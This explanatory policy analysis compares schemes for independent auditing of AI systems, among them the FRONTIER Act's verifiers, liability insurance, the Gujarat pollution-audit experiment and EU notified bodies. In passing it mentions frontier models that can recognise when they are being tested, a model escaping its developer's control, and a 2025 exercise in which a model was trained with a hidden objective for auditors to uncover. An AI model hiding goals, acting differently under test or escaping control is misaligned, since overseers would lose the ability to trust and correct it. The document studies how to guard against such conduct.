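Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and brings its users and developer $5 billion a year in benefits. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the benefits are 50 times larger. The model would still pass this test if the chance were 1 in 25. Few people would accept those odds from a chemical plant near their home, especially if others received most of the benefits.

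The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that AI companies would do this calculation themselves, despite their strong incentive to release their models. The objection is a little too harsh, because the IVO reviews the safeguards against the same test and the government can intervene. But the bill still leaves a private firm to decide how many dollars of benefit justify a small chance of many deaths, a kind of value judgment that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group thought only governments should make. The official could narrow the IVO's discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

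The bill could also miss some dangerous models. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold each year. The official is supposed to take such advances into account but may only raise the threshold, which would exempt more models.

### What an IVO would lose

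An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. If the official applied the independence requirement strictly, it could exclude most of the competent applicants, because many people who can test frontier models used to work at AI companies or have friends who still do.

The official would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep the license by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to record any doubts about a model's safety. An IVO would also lose its license if its methods became obsolete.

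The rule may be hard to enforce. Someone first has to discover, ideally before a disaster, that the safeguards were inadequate. The official could order an extra assessment to check the first one, but would need a second capable IVO. If only two or three exist, removing one could leave some of the world's largest AI developers without an assessor. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Three years later the Justice Department settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, reportedly in part because officials didn't want to reduce the big four firms to three. The bill asks Congress's audit office to report each year on the number and independence of IVOs, which would at least give early warning.

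An IVO that made a mistake would rarely pay damages. The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. The immunity is understandable, because a small nonprofit would probably refuse the work if every report exposed it to a billion-dollar judgment. But S&P and Moody's eventually paid for their inaccurate ratings, and an IVO under this bill would face much less legal risk than they did.

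The table compares the main schemes.

| | New York City | Illinois | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for some hiring tools | Yes, for large developers | No | Yes, if enacted |
| Who authorises the assessor? | Nobody | Nobody | A state agency | A federal official, for IVOs |
| Who chooses and pays it? | The employer or vendor | The developer | The company under assessment | The developer |
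| What can it see? | Data on who was selected | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Whatever the company agrees to show | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| What does it lose if it is wrong? | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation | Its designation, in some cases | Its license, but rarely any damages |

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, describes a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. Illinois's audits cover the same subjects, so the federal law would probably displace them. New York City's hiring law deals with discrimination, so it seems less likely to be displaced.

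The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors then narrowed the range of state laws affected, but ARI points out that the new version has no end date. The affected laws would therefore stay overridden unless Congress acted again.

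Timing could also cause a gap. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first one with room for clients got its license. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but said it wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Keeping those laws in force seems an easy improvement and would cost developers little, since those that meet the Illinois requirements already have to pay for an audit. State attorneys general would keep a role, because they could request the reports and sue developers for penalties.

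LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that, by autumn, Congress had taken no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

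### Auditors who don't exist yet

Industry groups have a practical objection to all of these laws. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent" and lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough people to do complicated audits. They want auditors to be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence, as accountants do.

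Much of this is true, and Britain's government reached a similar view of its own assurance market. However, the associations made their argument in a letter opposing AB 1405, which set up a registry with standards for auditors. They could reasonably prefer a national register to a Californian one. TechNet objected to SB 813 on the grounds that companies would face different and perhaps incompatible requirements in California, Ohio and Connecticut. But if legislators wait for a profession to form before they regulate it, and auditors wait for clients before they train, there may be neither regulation nor trained auditors.

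Illinois has started by creating demand for audits. Its audits will probably be uneven in the early years, but firms now have a reason to hire people who can do them. California is starting by setting up the profession, and the risk is that few good evaluators will apply for a designation that no company has to use. The FRONTIER Act has the best sequence of the three, since a very large developer would have to hire an IVO only after the government has licensed one that can do the work. Until then, the Act's yearly audit by an unlicensed third party would give evaluators some experience.

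### Insurance instead of verifiers

A more basic objection, raised in AI Frontiers, is that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, which gives the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk loses money when it is wrong.

Advocates of IVOs reply that verifiers would be accountable too. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, favors a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", and the FRONTIER Act's rule on losing a license is an attempt to provide that. In a list of questions and answers about the June draft, Lori Trahan's office (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly expects oversight by IVOs to evolve as fast as the technology.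 These are good arguments against fixed rules, but insurers are private and competitive as well, so they don't explain why an IVO would be a better judge than an insurer. Nor do they answer the complaint about who chooses the verifier. (The Institute for Law & AI is not simply hostile to the bill. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though one with flaws.)

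A stronger argument for IVOs comes from the arithmetic of very large losses. The figures below are invented. Suppose a law requires each developer to carry $2 billion of insurance.

| Event | Damage | Chance in a year | Expected damage | Insurer's expected payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious data leak | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Attack on a hospital network | $4 billion | 0.5% | $20 million | $10 million |
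| Catastrophe | $500 billion | 0.1% | $500 million | $2 million |

The catastrophe accounts for almost all of the expected damage but only a small part of the insurer's costs. Better safeguards that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save the public an average of $250 million a year and the insurer $1 million. Halving the chance of a data leak would save the insurer $5 million. A sensible insurer would therefore send its best inspectors to look for data leaks. Raising the required cover would help, but no insurer could pay out $500 billion.

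Insurers would also struggle to learn from experience. If six developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, one would happen about every 170 years, so an insurer that had badly misjudged the risk could go on collecting premiums for decades. It could price data leaks much more accurately after a few years of claims.

As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 paper that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage, but might well have done $100 billion, the developer would owe far more than $10 million. An insurer that had to cover such awards would start to care about near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes. A court would still have to estimate how bad the accident might have been, and experts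 for the two sides would probably disagree by a factor of a hundred.

American nuclear power is an example of compulsory insurance against rare disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident caused more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country would have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses. This gives each operator a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A shared pool might work for AI too, since OpenAI would take more interest in Meta's safeguards if it had to help pay for Meta's accidents. But the nuclear industry also has a federal regulator with inspectors at every plant,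 and nobody proposed that the insurers replace it.

Insurance and verification could also work together. To get its information, an insurer would probably hire the same evaluators who might otherwise become IVOs. Legislators could require the insurer to choose the IVO and pay it, with the cost included in the premium. The developer would still choose its insurer, so some pressure to be lenient would remain, but the insurer would lose money if its IVO missed an expensive fault. For catastrophes beyond the policy limit, the government would still have to check the IVO's work itself.

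Removing the developer's money from audits altogether is hard. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reproduced on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI. OpenAI provided it free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could pay that much for every investigation.

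In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government pay for evaluators, or arrange for developers to pay into a common pool, so that no evaluator would depend on any one company for income. But under Anthropic's plan each developer would still choose its own evaluator, whereas the pollution regulators in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the factories as well.

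## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the more polluting factories to submit annual pollution audits, because government inspections were failing. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of a group of factories and left it unchanged for the rest.

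### Strict rules and cheap reports

Under the old system, an audit team visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Team members needed relevant degrees, and the team had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

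A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory look, and factory owners had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up.

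### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for the new system and kept the other 240 as a comparison group.

Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically ten days later, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

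The money in the pool came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would put up with a compulsory fee.

### Too many readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges inspect a sample of plants in the comparison group too, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports under the old system with a second inspector's findings.

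The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The second inspectors found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The second inspectors didn't find the cluster of readings under the legal limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had simply cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The inspectors also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting a client would have had no reason to hide a very low reading, so some auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

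The next table covers all the pollutants, with approximate figures from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But for dust, auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just under the limit, while the second inspectors found that 14% were.

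Duflo and colleagues checked whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors by looking at audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time. There were 15 such firms in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

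The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This was because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits led plants to clean up when they had reason to fear the regulator's response. An accurate audit of an AI company would probably do little if nobody had the power or the will to act on it.

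Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change made auditors honest

Every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, flat fees and repeat measurements together, so the results can be attributed to the combination, but nobody can tell how much each change mattered. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that auditors become honest once clients stop choosing and paying them.

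Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors gain from being known as lenient, which weakens the deterrent effect of repeat measurements. Random assignment can't help much if the fee doesn't cover laboratory tests.

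Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, and something else could have changed for those plants at the same time. There is a weaker hint that the repeat measurements mattered too. When the colleges finally checked plants under the old system, audit firms became more accurate at old-system plants just after one of their clients was checked.

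India's national government has since adopted some of these ideas. It issued new environmental audit rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, which argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors. But companies can also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, as Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains. The rules also set up a register and an exam for auditors, but these offer limited reassurance because Gujarat's auditors were already certified.

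### Car inspections in New York

New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage. At the time of the study, a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The garage earns the same fee whether the car passes or fails, but it makes far more from repairs and servicing, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

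*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010. After allowing for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, it found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, a garage passed roughly one in 80 of the cars it should have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. The paper estimates that at least 39,000 more tests would have been failures if no garage had had a competitor within 0.2 miles.

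Cheating is the most likely explanation. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, and the rules made this easier to get away with on cars from before the 2001 model year. Competition raised pass rates for those cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. It made no difference at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, and Bennett and colleagues do not call the effect definitely causal.

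California's SB 813 bans payment by results but lets the company choose its assessor, so IVOs would probably face much the same pressure as New York's garages.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 US states that leave vehicle inspection to competing private firms, 11 that run it themselves and one that licenses a private monopoly. Drivers can't switch to a more lenient tester where the state or a monopoly does the inspections.

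### Auditors in clothing and other factories

Many multinational companies require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the buyer or the factory may pay for the audit. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Some of the workers couldn't get past locked exits and barred windows.

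Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) found that auditors with more training in auditing reported more violations, while those with higher educational qualifications didn't report significantly more. If the same is true in AI, Britain's planned assurance profession should emphasize practice at finding faults more than degrees.

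Nobody went back to these factories to check the auditors' findings, so a longer list of violations could sometimes mean only that the auditor was fussier. Factories that paid for their own audits may also have differed from the others in ways that the data didn't capture. Still, the evidence from both Gujarat and the supply chains suggests that auditors report fewer violations when the factory they audit pays them.

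The finding about returning auditors supports rotation, but rotation takes a lot of time when each new auditor needs months to understand a client. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time. The term could be fixed at perhaps three years, with the company unable to shorten or renew it. The auditor would then have time to learn the company's systems without worrying about winning the next contract.

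### The case for letting clients pay

It is reasonable for an AI company to pay for its own audit, since it profits from the product and taxpayers don't. It may also know better than an official which specialists understand its systems. Defenders of the usual arrangement add that an auditor has a reputation to protect, must follow professional rules and can face penalties for bad work.

Reputation had some value even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But plants that wanted clean reports looked for auditors known for giving them, and the 29-point gap suggests that many auditors preferred that reputation. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, but think American experience shows that it isn't enough without oversight. Issuer-paid credit ratings held up for about thirty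 years before they failed on mortgage securities.

Penalties work only if somebody looks for bad audits. Gujarat's regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor but rarely examined auditors' work closely. New York tried harder, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Garages with more rivals still passed more cars, though the cheating might have been worse without the enforcement.

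This evidence casts doubt on how well professional rules work, because Gujarat already had degree requirements, recertification and compulsory rotation. Better rules might help a little. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an AI company's lead auditor hold no direct equity in it, and that audit firms face limits on selling it other services. Earlier research that Short and colleagues cite supports those limits, because it found that auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell clients other services. But a client could still drop an auditor who follows both rules.

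### A common fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a system for AI that is close to Gujarat's. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An administrator, in whose governance neither the companies nor the IVOs had any say, would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but couldn't pick a different one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. (Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, which could receive money from such a fund.)

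Parts of this plan have precedents. Compulsory fees from companies fund the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, although the companies still choose their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer would both choose and pay its IVO.

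Much of the Gujarat system could probably work today for the hiring agent. A second tester can run the same matched pairs of applications through the same version of the agent. This is easier than comparing smoke readings, because a factory's emissions can change in ten days. Honest testers would still differ a little. If the agent treats the older applicant worse in 5% of pairs and each tester tries 1,000 pairs, their results should usually fall within two percentage points of each other. With 10,000 pairs each, the results should usually be within about 0.6 points. A regulator could investigate larger gaps and pay testers for accuracy. If a law capped the difference in interview rates at five points and hundreds of audits reported 4.8, the regulator would also have reason to check for invented numbers.

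The seller could still show the testers a better version than the one its customers use. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates and could similarly switch on their filters just for the day. Surprise visits solve this problem in factories, but they are less useful with a frontier model that can recognise a test, whoever runs it.

The bigger difficulty is the lack of agreed measurements for frontier models. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, no trusted measurement can settle the matter. Paying evaluators to agree with each other would make matters worse, because they would all adopt the most popular method, whether or not it was right. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of an approved plan, whatever they found, and have them disclose when no reliable method exists. Evaluators would then have less reason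 to please the client, but they still wouldn't be rewarded for being right.

A partial substitute is to plant faults and see which evaluators find them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are simulated. Anthropic ran an open version in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. An administrator could use such tests to decide which evaluators get work, though an evaluator who finds planted faults may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

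Random assignment also needs more evaluators than frontier AI has. In the second year of the experiment, 27 audit firms worked under Gujarat's new system, so a plant had little idea which one it would get. If only three organisations can assess a frontier developer and one has a conflict of interest, the developer can stay on good terms with the other two. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all already have agreements with OpenAI, so whichever of them was drawn to assess OpenAI would have an existing relationship with it. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each IVO only for particular kinds of work, which is sensible but leaves fewer candidates in each draw. They would also use part of the fund to train newcomers.

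Hiring software is a better place to start. If even one in twenty of Britain's 524 AI assurance companies could run a competent bias test, a regulator there would have about as many testers to draw from as Gujarat's did.

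## The European Union's AI Act and its notified bodies

Under the European Union's AI Act, software that screens job applicants counts as *high-risk*. The seller of the hiring agent will have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before it can sell to employers there. It can assess the agent itself, without an outside assessor, then declare that the agent complies and add the CE mark used on products such as toys and kettles.

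### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. One covers sensitive uses in eight areas, such as biometrics, education, employment and policing. The other covers AI that affects safety in products that European law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

Where the Act requires an outside assessment, a *notified body* carries it out. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private testing firms, that member states have designated to assess products under EU law. The table applies the assessment routes in the European Commission's *Article 43* to three systems. Its dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

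| | Hiring agent | Software that detects anger in callers' voices | AI in a medical scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why it is high-risk | Employment | Biometrics | Safety of a product |
| Who assesses it | The seller | A notified body, unless the seller fully applies official standards | Usually a notified body, under the medical device rules |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | There is none | The seller | The manufacturer |
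| When the duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Notified bodies have a role in only one of the eight areas, biometrics. The Act's drafters reasoned that product certifiers had plenty of experience with physical safety but much less with AI's other risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The hiring agent could therefore eventually need outside assessment.

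### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives engineers little to test against. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing more precise technical standards, called *harmonised standards*. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it have a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

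If a harmonised standard set out how to test hiring software for bias against older people, and a seller followed it, a regulator who doubted the software would have to show that it still broke the law. Without a harmonised standard, the seller has to justify its own method. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the seller this protection, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

The European presumption depends on following a standard rather than holding a certificate, unlike the one California dropped from SB 813, so an assessor can't simply sell it. But a seller that assesses itself decides, at least at first, whether it has followed the standard.

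A seller of a biometric system may assess its own product if it applies a harmonised standard in full. The seller must use a notified body only if the standards are missing, the Commission has published them with restrictions, or the seller hasn't fully applied them. (The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards organisations don't produce standards.) A testing firm might reasonably hesitate to spend money on becoming a notified body for biometrics if it could lose much of the work once the standards come out.

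### Two routes to the CE mark

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure that applies to the hiring agent. The seller checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed and monitors the agent as the documents describe.

The seller then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the agent in an EU database and adds a digital CE mark. By signing, the seller takes legal responsibility for the agent's compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. A large company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the agent, so the 58-year-old applicant would learn that an AI system had been involved, but not how that system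 treats older people.

If no harmonised standards exist, the company with the voice software must apply to a notified body of its choice, which examines its quality system and technical documents. The European Commission's *Annex VII* allows the notified body full access to the training and test data where it needs them. The body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model's parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable way to check compliance.

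If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. The body then audits the company periodically. The company must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. If the software fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

Both products carry a CE mark, but the mark on the voice software also includes the notified body's identification number. Buyers can use the number to tell the two routes apart, though probably few know to look for it.

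The Act makes it harder to shop for a certificate. An applicant must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. A company can still go elsewhere after a refusal, but the next assessor should know about it. Credit raters had no such system when banks took their mortgage securities from one agency to another. Assessors still face pressure to be lenient, because the company chooses and pays them.

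For some systems, the provider apparently cannot choose the notified body. If a developer builds biometric software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission gives the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly, according to the text of the amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This goes about halfway toward Gujarat's experiment, which took both the choice and the payment away from factories. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

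### How a testing firm becomes a notified body

A testing firm applies to the *notifying authority* in its own country and lists the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. It usually attaches a certificate from the national accreditor, but it can submit other evidence. The authority checks that the firm is independent of the companies it will assess and of their competitors. It also checks that the firm does no consultancy that would create a conflict of interest, employs enough qualified staff and carries liability insurance.

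The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is how the procedure gets its name. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it isn't. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only bodies that have been through the procedure may carry out assessments under the Act.

The notifying authority still supervises the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state doesn't act. A firm that loses its designation must cancel any certificates it shouldn't have issued. Its other certificates can remain valid for nine months, or longer with an extension, if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

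A notified body has a clearer source of authority than AIUC, and more to lose. But a company can choose a notified body anywhere in the EU, so if one country supervises its notified bodies loosely, companies from the other 26 can use them.

### The position in late 2026

The European Union postponed the duties for the eight sensitive areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028, because the standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities. A system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly. This gives sellers a reason to launch before December 2027, although a seller that regularly replaces the model inside its agent may not benefit for long.

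The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October, and CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In July 2026 EU legislators still described the standards as delayed.

Progress on notified bodies was also slow. By 17 June 2026, nine member states had designated both types of authority the Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had designated none, according to the Future of Life Institute. A country without a notifying authority can't designate notified bodies. In March, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation supports an application for designation but doesn't replace it. TÜV SÜD, a competitor, sells companies a voluntary assessment and says in an undated announcement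 that the process for designating notified bodies is still under way. These announcements suggest that few firms, if any, had an AI designation by the spring.

Medical device makers depend on notified bodies that already have plenty of other work. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports concerns that delays could hold up AI devices. Temporarily, existing notified bodies for medical devices and some other products may assess the AI in those products if their current designation already covers the Act's main tests of independence and competence. They must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

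### The breast implants that passed every audit

Europe has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, and the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, shows how one dealt with a dishonest client. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system and, under later rules, examine the implants' design file. European law didn't explicitly require it to test any implants.

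TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP stated in its documents that it used an approved medical gel, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper mixture made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted ordering staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. TÜV Rheinland never examined an implant or the company's business records during that time. The purchase records could have exposed the fraud, since PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

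French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. Mas went to prison for fraud. Because PIP went bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. Germany's federal court asked the EU's Court of Justice, which answered in February 2017 (case C-219/15), what a notified body's duties were. The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to do whatever was necessary to find out. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients could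 claim damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to be suspicious.

TÜV Rheinland had a reasonable defense, because PIP had set out to deceive it and TÜV Rheinland had carried out the checks that the rules listed. But it is odd to give an auditor a duty that begins only when evidence appears, because an auditor who never opens the purchase ledger is unlikely to find that evidence.

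French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon held the firm liable, and in 2015 an appeal court reversed the decision. France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in 2021 that the firm had been negligent but limited compensation to women who received their implants from September 2006 onwards. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered the firm to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each.

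A notified body for AI would probably face the same uncertainty, since liability still depends largely on national law. But the Act requires it to carry insurance, so a successful claimant should be able to collect something.

### Stricter rules and fewer assessors

The PIP case was one sign of trouble, and a 2012 investigation was another. Reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant based on one that its manufacturer had recalled as dangerous, and approached notified bodies in several countries. At least one was ready to approve the design, and the reporters were free to keep trying notified bodies until they found it.

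In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and sent teams from several countries to inspect the notified bodies themselves. A new regulation followed in 2017 and took full effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, test samples, and have more medical expertise on their staff. Every notified body had to apply again for designation.

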